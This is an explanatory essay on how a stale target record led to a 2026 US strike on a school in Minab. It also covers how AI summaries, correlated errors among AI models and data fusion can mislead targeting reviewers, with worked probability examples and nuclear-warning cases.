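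The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. In satellite images from 2013, the school and the base share one compound. Cohen and colleagues found that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times (2026) compared images and found that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and walls that were now blue and pink. Anyone could see the play area on Google Earth from 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In an image from December 2025, dozens of people appear to be playing in the courtyard.

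The US target record did not change when the site did. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the official target database, still coded the school building as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times. The missile therefore hit the building the officers had chosen, which they mistakenly believed was military.

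Under normal procedure, intelligence officers update old DIA entries with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March the investigators could not yet explain why nobody had caught the error this way. The entry was also part of the database's coverage of Iran's navy, which the DIA had given less attention than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

### The analyst's note

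One analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst used a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody updated the official entry.

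The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in data. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. A reviewer in 2026 who searched only MIDB would have missed the 2019 note. To find it, the reviewer had to know the other tool existed and have permission to use it.

The public sources were easier to search. Reuters found that archived copies of the school's website placed the school next to the Guard compound. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings. A reviewer who searched online for a few minutes could have found reason to order a new image.

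The age of the imagery is less clear than most accounts suggest. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, while CNN's sources said the record was more than ten years old. An image from seven years before the strike would date from about 2019, when the separate entrances and the playground already existed. If both figures are right, someone either failed to compare the image with the older record or looked at the image and did not recognise a school. The second mistake is easy to make with overhead imagery because military bases have sports fields too.

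### The age warnings

In July 2026 CNN, relying on three anonymous sources, reported that commanders had received warnings about the old data. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) summarizes the report in detail. The target database produced automatic warnings that the intelligence on some Iranian targets was years out of date. Common Dreams quotes the sources as saying this intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Each target required a senior officer's approval to go on a strike list, and senior commanders approved the lists despite the warnings. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

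Analysts had thousands of records to update before the campaign and could not finish. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, adds that planners had reportedly put hundreds of new locations on the lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks. The analysts gave priority to moving targets and to places that posed an immediate threat to US forces. They gave lower priority to fixed sites, including the facility next to the school.

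This order makes sense for protecting aircrews and ships, but it protects civilians poorly. If a missile launcher has moved since it was last observed, a missile aimed at its old coordinates may hit empty ground. But a barracks that has become a school is still at the same coordinates, so a missile aimed there hits the children inside.

A warning is also less useful if it appears on most of the list. If 900 of 1,000 targets carry the same age warning, it can't help a commander choose which ten to examine first. A more helpful warning would combine the record's age with the likely harm from an error, so that an old entry for a building in a town ranked above one for a radar station in the desert.

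Staff could also have checked the records through target vetting, an optional process that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said no command has an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

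Cuts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered before the war had also shrunk Central Command's civilian-harm team, whose job was to prevent civilian deaths, from ten people to one, according to Harici. Such units across the Pentagon lost about 90 per cent of their staff and had fewer than 20 people left, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A larger team would have been looking for schools, though it might still have missed this one among thousands of targets.

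### Human error or overreliance on AI

The accounts published in March 2026 blamed people rather than AI. Former military officials told Albergotti that analysts had overlooked changes in the satellite images and public information about the school, and that AI would probably not have made this error. Investigators had examined whether AI models or data-processing software were at fault, but officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably ordinary human error, not new technology. The newspaper compared the strike with the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when the CIA used old maps and mistook the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

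In September 2026 officials involved in the internal investigation gave Bloomberg a different account. They listed overreliance on AI among the causes of the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Erfan, whose newsletter is openly partisan, cites Bloomberg as reporting that staff used Maven to do work on target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. A Chinese television summary of the investigation, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), attributes this expectation to US officials. Erfan's headline goes further than the evidence, because the officials named several causes and the Pentagon had published no findings.

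Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike.

Another version gives Maven a larger role. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. If that is right, the software did more than pass on an old entry. Erfan and the Chinese summary mention only the missing flag, so the claim needs better support. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which could be true whether or not Maven recommended the site.

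Most of these accounts are compatible. Analysts failed to correct the official record for years before the war, and some staff may then have failed to check it because they thought Maven had done so. Like the sources quoted in March, the September officials were anonymous, but they took part in the investigation and had six more months of evidence, which is a reason to give their account more weight.

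Users can treat the absence of a flag as evidence that there is no problem only if the software would have flagged one. If 10 per cent of target records are out of date, a check for old data with the same error rates as the launcher detector in the earlier example reduces the chance that an unflagged record is out of date to about 1 per cent. If the software doesn't check for old data, the chance stays at 10 per cent, and staff who wrongly believe that it does check underestimate the risk almost ninefold.

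Accounts differ on whether Maven could have made this check on 28 February. The Asser Institute, a Dutch research centre for international law, wrote in March that platforms like Maven can flag the age of data and prompt users to verify it. Planners choose which datasets the system uses, so if old data got through, the institute would blame how they had set it up. Palantir's statement suggests instead that the agencies that supplied the data were responsible.

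CNN's report that warnings were ignored is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that staff expected warnings and did not get them. Perhaps the warnings appeared in the target database, where senior officers approved the entries, but not on the Maven screens that other staff used. If so, the fix would be to show each warning wherever the target is later displayed.

### The unpublished investigation

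The Pentagon completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week and found that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, DIA analysts would normally have reviewed all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this stage as of early July. One US official told CNN that a separate investigation by a general from outside Central Command was meant to replace it. Another source said the two could have run at the same time.

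The investigating general submitted a report to Central Command in April. In May, the head of the command told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, a group of 25 senators demanded the full report and an unclassified version within a week. In October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections (DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). The report was still unpublished on 23 October, and the administration had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

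The secrecy also kept information from people who were still choosing targets. Cohen writes that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. Other staff could have used it to search for similar errors. If a correction for one fixed site was stored in an unlinked tool, corrections for others may have been too, and staff could have searched for them without first establishing who was to blame.

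### Automatic checks of target records

After the strike, Palantir added record-checking functions to Maven. According to Erfan, the company told Bloomberg that these functions re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The description does not include a detection rate or a false alarm rate, and users need both to judge how much to trust a target that was not flagged.

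Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review every mismatch, according to The Decoder. This would probably have worked in Minab, because the school was easy to find in public sources. But public maps also contain mistakes, and an enemy could mark an ammunition store as a clinic to protect it, so a mismatch should lead to a new image of the site. If the software removed every mismatched site from the list, commanders would also lose correct targets.

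The extra work could be modest. If 20 of 1,000 fixed targets have become civilian sites, a checker with the launcher detector's error rates would produce 67 flags, 18 of them correct. If tracing each flag took one person 20 minutes, a team of 20 could trace all 67 in little more than an hour. Two civilian sites would remain among the 933 unflagged targets, and staff who treated those targets as cleared would probably miss them.

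An age limit would be stricter than a warning because the software would refuse to put a target on a strike list until someone had confirmed it with an observation newer than a set date. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the 25 senators asked the Pentagon for a plan to prevent similar errors but did not prescribe an age limit or any other specific rule.

A sensible limit depends on how fast a type of target changes. If a share *r* of sites changes use each year, the share of records that are wrong after *t* years is:

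1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

At 2 per cent a year, about 18 per cent of ten-year-old records would be wrong. To keep that share below a chosen level *p*, the oldest permitted record has an age of:

*t* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *r*)

With *p* at 5 per cent, invented but plausible rates of change give very different limits:

| Target | Assumed rate of change | Oldest permitted observation |
|---|---|---|
| Runway | 0.5 per cent a year | 10 years |
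| Building in a town | 2 per cent a year | 2.5 years |
| Missile launcher on a truck | 50 per cent a day | Just under 2 hours |

A single limit for all targets would be far too strict for runways or far too loose for launchers. Planners could also accept less risk where a mistake would kill many people. For a building in a town, lowering *p* to 1 per cent would shorten the limit from two and a half years to six months.

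The limit must apply to the date of the observation, not the last edit, because an officer in a hurry could update the edit date by opening the entry and saving it again. Even a new observation helps only if someone compares it with the old one. Staff reviewed the Minab site several times after 2019 without correcting the official entry.

The main objection to a firm limit is that commanders may need to strike before anyone can renew the records. If 3,000 records had expired and each took 20 minutes to check, a team of 20 would need about six working days. That is too slow for responding to a surprise attack, but the United States chose when to attack, and the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. An exception for emergencies could require a senior officer to approve each expired target separately and record the reason. Approving a whole list at once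 would take much less effort, but the commander might not know that one entry was a roadside building with a playground behind it.

### Citations in AI summaries

When language models summarise intelligence reports, they add another step between the reviewer and the original observation. Many summarising tools attach citations to their sentences, but these can be wrong. Sometimes the cited document doesn't exist, which the reviewer discovers when trying to open it. The error is harder to notice when the document is real and concerns the right place but doesn't support the sentence.

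For example, suppose a report describes a "possible naval storage building" in an image from 2013, and the model's summary reads, "The building is a naval store." The link works and the coordinates match, but the summary leaves out the uncertainty and the date. A reviewer who checks only that the report exists will miss both omissions.

To check a cited sentence, a reviewer has to find the exact passage in the source and compare the two on place, date, numbers and degree of certainty. At two minutes per sentence, a summary of 15 sentences takes half an hour. A reviewer with five minutes can check only two or three sentences, and should choose the ones the decision depends on, such as a claim that a building is military.

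*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports how often cited sources fail to support a model's answers. The researchers put 800 medical questions to seven language models, split the answers into separate statements and used software to check about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support between 50 and 90 per cent of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could search the web, did comparatively well, but its sources did not support about 30 per cent of its statements. Doctors independently checked the software's judgements and largely confirmed them.

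These percentages don't carry over to Maven, which uses newer models on different kinds of documents. An unsupported statement can also be true, because the model may have learned the fact in training. But that is little help to the reviewer of an intelligence summary, who can't find out where the fact came from or how old it is.

Even a low error rate per sentence matters in a long summary. If 5 per cent of sentences lack support and the errors are spread at random, a summary of 15 sentences has a 54 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence. If the errors cluster in a few summaries, the chance is lower. A unit can measure its error rate by drawing 100 cited sentences at random from recent summaries and checking them by hand. At two minutes each, this takes about three hours and 20 minutes. If ten fail, the true rate probably lies between 5 and 18 per cent.

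Software can do part of this work by comparing each sentence with the cited passage and sending doubtful pairs to a person, much as was done in the medical study. It can't find a relevant document that the summary never cites. A model could have summarised the official database entry for Minab with perfect citations and still called the school a military building, because the 2019 note was in another tool. Even with access to both, a model might leave out one contrary note among dozens of older entries that agree. To catch such an omission, a reviewer has to search the sources directly for the coordinates and read the newest entries first.

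## Confirmation from an independent source

A reviewer may trace an assessment back to a single blurred photograph. The reviewer then needs an independent source, meaning one that is no more likely to be wrong when the first source is wrong. A radio intercept, a radar track or a soldier with binoculars might work. A good independent source can settle a doubtful alert within minutes, but another source that shares the photograph's faults adds much less than it seems to.

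### How much a second source adds

In the earlier example, an image model raised 670 alerts for missile launchers, of which 180 (27 per cent) were true. Suppose the unit also has a receiver that detects radio signals from launcher crews, and that this receiver confirms 80 per cent of the true alerts and 10 per cent of the false ones.

The strength of a confirmation is its likelihood ratio (LR). This is the probability of getting the confirmation if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. The receiver's ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. If the sources are conditionally independent, analysts can multiply their ratios:

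posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

Prior odds are the odds before the confirmations, and posterior odds are the odds after them. The image alert starts with odds of 180 to 490, or 0.37. Multiplying by 8 gives 2.9, which is a probability of 75 per cent. If a ground observer of the same quality also reports a launcher, the odds rise to 23.5 and the probability to 96 per cent. Counting vehicles gives the same answer:

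| Sources that agree | Launchers | Other vehicles | Chance that the alert is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 180 | 490 | 27 per cent |
| Image model and receiver | 144 | 49 | 75 per cent |
| Image model, receiver and observer | 115 | 5 | 96 per cent |

With each added check, a commander also misses more real launchers. One who required all three sources to agree would miss 85 of the 200 in the area. An unconfirmed alert can still be true. The receiver fails to confirm 36 launchers and 441 other vehicles, so an alert it doesn't confirm has a 7.5 per cent chance of being true, almost four times the base rate of 2 per cent. If the receiver was out of range, that chance stays at 27 per cent.

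Conditional independence means that the receiver's errors are unrelated to the image model's, given what the vehicle actually is. For example, the receiver must be no more likely to report a launcher for harmless vehicles that the image model flagged than for those it didn't. Two good sensors often agree because both are usually right, so frequent agreement is not a sign of dependence. To test for independence, a unit can collect 100 false image alerts and count how many the receiver confirmed. About ten would fit independence, while 50 would suggest a shared fault.

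### Common-cause errors

An enemy could park an inflatable launcher in a field with a radio transmitter inside. The decoy would fool both the image model and the receiver, even though they have no parts in common. This is a common-cause error, in which one fault makes several sources wrong together. If such decoys are widespread, the receiver might confirm 90 per cent of true alerts and 50 per cent of false ones, giving it a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Its confirmation would then raise the probability that an alert is true from 27 per cent to only about 40 per cent. Staff who didn't know about the decoys would still put that probability at 75 per cent.

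A modest correlation between errors is enough to cause this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two false alarm rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. If the image model's rate is 5 per cent, the receiver's is 10 per cent and their errors are unrelated, both raise a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of harmless vehicles. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 2.5 per cent, so the receiver confirms about half of the image model's false alarms.

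Astronomers who watch for exploding stars have built a warning network on the same principle. A detector may join if it averages no more than one false alarm a week, and the network announces an explosion only when separate detectors raise alarms within 10 seconds of each other. *SNEWS*, a paper describing the network, sets a target of one false announcement per century. Two detectors at the permitted limit would raise a joint false alarm by chance about once in 580 years. But if one false alarm in a hundred came from a cause that affected both detectors, they would raise a joint false alarm about every two years.

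### Sources that only look independent

Asking a second office to confirm a target helps only if that office has different evidence. Two headquarters can each "confirm" a target by looking up the same database entry. If that entry is out of date, as it was for the school in Minab, both will make the same mistake.

One sensor can also feed several products. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 missile warning instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Under that instruction, the same infrared satellites supplied both the warning system for regional battlefields and the one for attacks on North America, so an officer who received alerts from both might have been seeing a single observation reported twice. The instruction may since have been replaced, although Hayes thinks the basic design still holds.

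The warning system already had rules against counting a report twice. Operators sent each message over a fast link and a slower backup, and software deleted the second copy. If a crew reported one missile launch under two track numbers, it had to cancel one immediately. These rules depend on standard messages with numbers and times. Ordinary intelligence reports are harder to match because each office rewrites them in its own words.

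In circular reporting, documents repeat a claim without naming its original source, so they can look like independent confirmation. For example, a drone crew reports a "possible launcher". An allied service includes the launcher in its daily summary without naming the crew, and a news site quotes the summary. A language model then finds three documents that agree, although all three rest on the crew's observation. A reviewer can catch this by writing the original observer next to each document and counting the different observers. If nobody can identify the observer behind a report, the reviewer should not count it as a separate confirmation.

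AI systems may be especially prone to this error. In a commentary for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Amyn Jan and Mitzi Perdue describe an online forum where only AI agents could post. When a claim appeared often enough, the agents took the repetition as proof. Jan and Perdue do not report how often this happened.

An analyst who has already seen the AI's answer is also a weaker second source. Someone looking at a blurred vehicle labeled "launcher" may mistake a shadow for a launch tube. To get an independent reading, a supervisor can give the analyst the image without the label and ask what it shows, rather than whether it shows a launcher. Mixing in a few images that the AI did not flag keeps the analyst from assuming that it flagged them all. The analyst may take a few minutes longer without the label, but this check requires no new sensor.

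Synthetic online content can imitate a crowd of witnesses. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, warns that one AI system can run thousands of false accounts, each with its own posting history, and can produce fake satellite images of military deployments. CEPA's commentary reports that one Russian disinformation network published more than six million coordinated articles in a year. If ten real, independent witnesses each double the odds that a convoy exists, together they multiply those odds by about 1,000. Ten accounts run by one operator count as one witness at most, and they add no evidence if the enemy would have posted the same stories without a convoy.

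Real witnesses can also look coordinated, because neighbours post within the same hour and share the same video. A reviewer who dismisses every cluster of similar posts will therefore miss real attacks. Krohley proposes relying more on people who have seen the place themselves, and having them write structured reports that the military's AI systems can use. Such observers avoid the problem of synthetic posts, but they take time to reach a site, and a physical decoy may fool them too.

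### How data fusion hides shared sources

Data fusion is the automatic combination of readings from several sensors into one result. Richter and Tom (2026) write in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps working if a sensor fails and can speed up detection. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI-driven fusion to reduce false alarms in American nuclear warning and to speed up confirmation. According to the Federation of American Scientists' workshop report *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the United States already uses rule-based AI to fuse early-warning data from several command centres.

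These advantages come with a risk of double counting. Suppose fusion software receives the image alert, the receiver's confirmation and a report from a neighbouring unit that relays the receiver's signal. If the software treats these as three independent sources, it will display 96 per cent instead of the correct 75. A reviewer who sees only "launcher, 96 per cent" cannot notice the duplicate. If the screen also listed each sensor with its reading and time, the reviewer could spot two identical entries in seconds.

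An article in War on the Rocks describes an imagined sergeant in this position. New machine-learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible to him. When the system reports an incoming missile, he has less than two minutes to evaluate and report it, and he can't tell whether the system has malfunctioned. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop were less worried about AI results that people could check without time pressure. For the sergeant to check the system's report in time, designers would have to keep the separate sensor readings available and make them quick to compare.

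Fusion software can avoid some double counting if every reading carries a permanent label with its original sensor and time. The program can then count all copies of a reading once. This works for a relayed signal but not for a decoy with a transmitter, because the camera and the receiver observe the decoy separately.

### Dual phenomenology

American missile warning requires "dual phenomenology", meaning that two systems that work on different physical principles must confirm an attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground-based radars detect radio waves reflected from the missile or its warheads. Sunlight that dazzles an infrared sensor does not create a radar echo. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) reports that under current doctrine the United States can launch its silo-based missiles on warning only if both satellites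 and radars have detected the attack.

Two satellites of the same type don't meet this standard. The 2011 instruction called for two infrared sensors to view the same region from different angles, which helps analysts locate a missile and work out its type. But both sensors would detect the heat from a large fire on the ground, so their agreement doesn't rule out a false alarm.

Radar confirmation costs time because the missile has to climb above the radar's horizon. Wright and Fetter compare an ordinary intercontinental missile with a weapon that travels part of the way round the Earth in a very low orbit:

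| Event | Ordinary missile | Low-orbit weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Warning teams report their first confidence level | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9 to 10 minutes | 9 to 10 minutes |
| Radars detect the weapon | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Warheads explode | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |

After radar confirms an attack, the president has about 20 minutes left if the weapon is an ordinary missile and about five if it is the low-orbit weapon. When the low-orbit weapon flies at an altitude of 120 kilometres, radars can detect it from perhaps 1,000 kilometres away, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for a missile on a normal path. Its target may also remain uncertain until two minutes before impact, when it finishes the engine burn that brings it down. Wright and Fetter still think the United States would have time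 to order a response. They are more worried about a weapon disguised as a satellite, which might give only a few minutes' warning.

The rule also increases the number of missed attacks. If satellites detect 98 per cent of launches and radars detect 90 per cent, and their failures are unrelated, both will detect the same launch only about 88 per cent of the time. Gaps in coverage make this worse. The 2011 instruction rated a warning system "green" if it covered at least 75 per cent of the threat area, so a radar network with the best rating could leave a quarter of that area without radar confirmation. Even a correct confirmation may come too late to help. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) treats this as a missed warning and describes designing a warning system as a trade-off between missed warnings and false alerts.

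Commanders facing short-range missiles make the opposite choice. Their troops may have only minutes to take cover, so under the 2011 instruction crews put speed ahead of certainty, even though this meant more false reports. Crews had to cancel any false report, but failing to report a qualifying missile counted as failing the mission. This makes sense when the response is to shelter, since a false alarm takes up a few minutes of the troops' time, whereas one that led to a nuclear launch would be catastrophic.

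China has both infrared satellites and large warning radars, so it could adopt a similar rule. Richter and Tom think it probably hasn't. Chinese researchers write a good deal about fusing sensor data and using AI to recognise false alarms, and an earlier analysis of 904 Chinese technical publications on AI found more concern about missed threats than false ones. But published research is only indirect evidence of secret launch procedures, and Richter and Tom say they cannot judge with high confidence. They would take separate assessments for each type of sensor as a sign that China uses dual phenomenology.

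Two systems that rely on different physics can still share some causes of error. A rocket carrying a weather satellite produces real heat and a real radar echo, so both systems will correctly report a launch, but neither can observe what the rocket's owner intends. The rule also does not protect against a fault in a computer that handles both signals, a problem that has been involved in past nuclear false alarms.

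### A second AI model as the second source

A staff with no spare drone or receiver may ask another AI model to check the first one's answer, which takes seconds. Whether this counts as independent confirmation depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors in three datasets: 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, and 20 models' ratings of 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions.

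Kim and colleagues counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. In the set of 71 models this happened 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. In the larger set it was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the companies had announced no link between them. A buyer therefore can't conclude that two models are independent just because they come from different suppliers.

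Some of these shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models had apparently got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models had chosen the same answer because the test was flawed. A military unit could make the same mistake if it scored models against an outdated target database and counted correct updates as errors.

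Newer models still agree with one another more than with people. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 diagnose what had gone wrong in 100 maths tutoring dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the diagnoses that human experts had agreed on. Human diagnoses can be wrong too, but a teacher who trusted the models because they agreed would have overestimated how closely they matched the experts.

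Gorbett and colleagues came closest to the military question because their models judged whether fixed claims were true. They tested 15 openly available models on five datasets. Of the claims that both models in a pair accepted, up to 37 per cent were false. The correlation between errors in the models' text answers averaged 0.25, close to the 0.3 in the launcher example. If a second image model behaved the same way, its agreement would raise a 27 per cent alert to about 40 per cent rather than 75. This estimate is rough because the experiment used text, not pictures of vehicles.

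Choosing a second model from a different family reduced shared errors only slightly, and not consistently. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal signals, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9 per cent of the time in different-family pairs, compared with 9.8 per cent in same-family pairs, and another way of reading the signals reversed this small advantage. The accuracy of each model mattered more, so a unit that replaces an accurate checker with a less accurate one from a different company may end up with more shared errors.

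### Voting, critics and repeated questions

A staff could also ask many models and accept the majority's answer. If nine models were each right two times out of three and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 85 per cent of the time. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They judged, among other things, whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of *k* models is approximately:

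effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average error correlation)

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 count as 2.2 effective votes, and even hundreds of models at that correlation would count as fewer than 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, while independent voters of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. A panel of people doing the same work counted as four to six effective votes.

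In most published comparisons, the majority did no better than the best single model:

| Test | Models | Majority correct | Best model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs, first dataset | 9 | 72.0 per cent | 71.8 per cent |
| Kohli, sentence pairs, second dataset | 9 | 77.7 per cent | 84.2 per cent |
| Kohli, choosing between two explanations | 9 | 88.7 per cent | 91.2 per cent |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3 per cent | 90.5 per cent |

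The last row comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so the right answer often lost the vote. The comparison slightly favours the best model, because researchers identified it after marking the answers. A unit without relevant test results wouldn't know which model to pick, and voting at least protects it from picking the worst.

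Combining models can't help with questions that all of them get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems and found 17 that every model failed, so no vote among them could exceed 94.8 per cent accuracy. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models had predicted fewer than half as many such failures, so a unit needs to test all its models together.

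A more varied panel does somewhat better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared deliberately varied panels with others of similar ability. On each of ten tests, the varied panels gave 0.2 to 4.3 fewer wrong majority answers per 100 questions. On the test with the largest reduction, they also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority. For a target identification, no majority may be a useful result, because the staff then know to send a drone. Several versions of one model add little variety. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, a large family whose errors are almost perfectly correlated counts as about one vote, however many members it has.

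A simple majority is also not always the best threshold. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models. Setting the number of votes required according to how serious each kind of mistake is, and allowing for errors the models share, reduced expected loss by about 16 per cent compared with majority voting. A unit could require eight votes out of nine before classifying a building as military, but only two before sending a drone to observe it.

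A critic model looks for faults in another model's answer. Kim and colleagues found that critics overrated weaker models, because they marked an answer correct when they would have made the same mistake, and underrated models more accurate than themselves. A unit that used an older, cheaper model to check its best one would therefore reject some correct assessments. Critics may be more useful when they examine the reasoning as well as the conclusion. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports better results from this approach than from voting or a model acting as judge. In military use, the critic would also need the original image or report, since coherent reasoning can start from a false description of a photograph.

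Putting the same question to one model several times catches random slips. If the model gives four different answers in five attempts, the reviewer knows not to rely on any of them. But a model that always mistakes a hospital's generator for a radar unit will probably do so all five times. Chen found that a varied group of models beat repeated answers from a single model of similar quality.

Asking the opposite question reveals some errors that repeating the same question misses. A reviewer can ask separately whether a building is in military use and whether it is not. If a model answers yes to both, the reviewer knows without outside evidence that one answer is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues give an example with 100 pairs of opposite claims. Two models both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those, both also accept the true claim, and the contradiction reveals the error. The other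 four errors go undetected because both models are consistently wrong. In the worst case in their experiments, the method proved that at least 11 per cent of the jointly accepted claims were false, when the true figure was 37 per cent.

A second model is still worth a few seconds, mainly for the cases where it disagrees with the image model. With false alarm rates of 5 and 10 per cent and an error correlation of 0.3, it would not flag about 250 of the image model's 490 false alerts. If it also missed a tenth of the real launchers, it would not flag 18 of the 180 true alerts. Discarding every alert on which the models disagree would lose those 18 launchers, so the unit does better to send these alerts to an analyst. The alerts on which both models agree still include about 240 false ones, and the unit needs the radio receiver or the observer on the ground to find them.

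## Separate communication channels

A separate communication channel, such as a telephone line to a radar crew, lets people confirm information without going through the system being checked. A soldier near a suspected missile launcher may see at once that it is a water truck, but this helps the commander only if the soldier's report arrives intact. In 1979 and 1980, American officers used separate channels to find out that computer warnings of a Soviet nuclear attack were false, and declassified papers record how long this took.

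### Reports that pass through the system in doubt

Suppose the soldier types "water truck, no launch tubes" into the decision support system that raised the alert. The software may attach the report to the wrong vehicle. A language model may shorten the report to "vehicle observed", and fusion software may then count it as a second sighting. The commander's screen may then show "launcher, confirmed by ground observer", although the observer reported the opposite.

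Even occasional faults of this kind make an observation much less useful. In the earlier launcher example, a source that confirms 80 per cent of true alerts and 10 per cent of false ones raises the chance that an alert is true from 27 to 75 per cent. Suppose the observer is just as accurate, but the system turns one report in five into a confirmation, whatever the observer wrote. The commander then receives a confirmation for 84 per cent of true alerts and 28 per cent of false ones, and a confirmation raises the chance to only 52 per cent. If the system does this to half of the reports, the figure is 38 per cent.

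A phone call does not help check a system's report if the person at the other end is only repeating it. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre phoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, to say that a warning system had detected a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. Odom wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The call came over a separate line, but it only passed on the radar's mistake. Senators Hart and Goldwater explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the radar had picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

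The same thing could easily happen with Maven, because a colleague in another headquarters may be reading from it too. The caller has to reach someone who can look at the sensor's own output.

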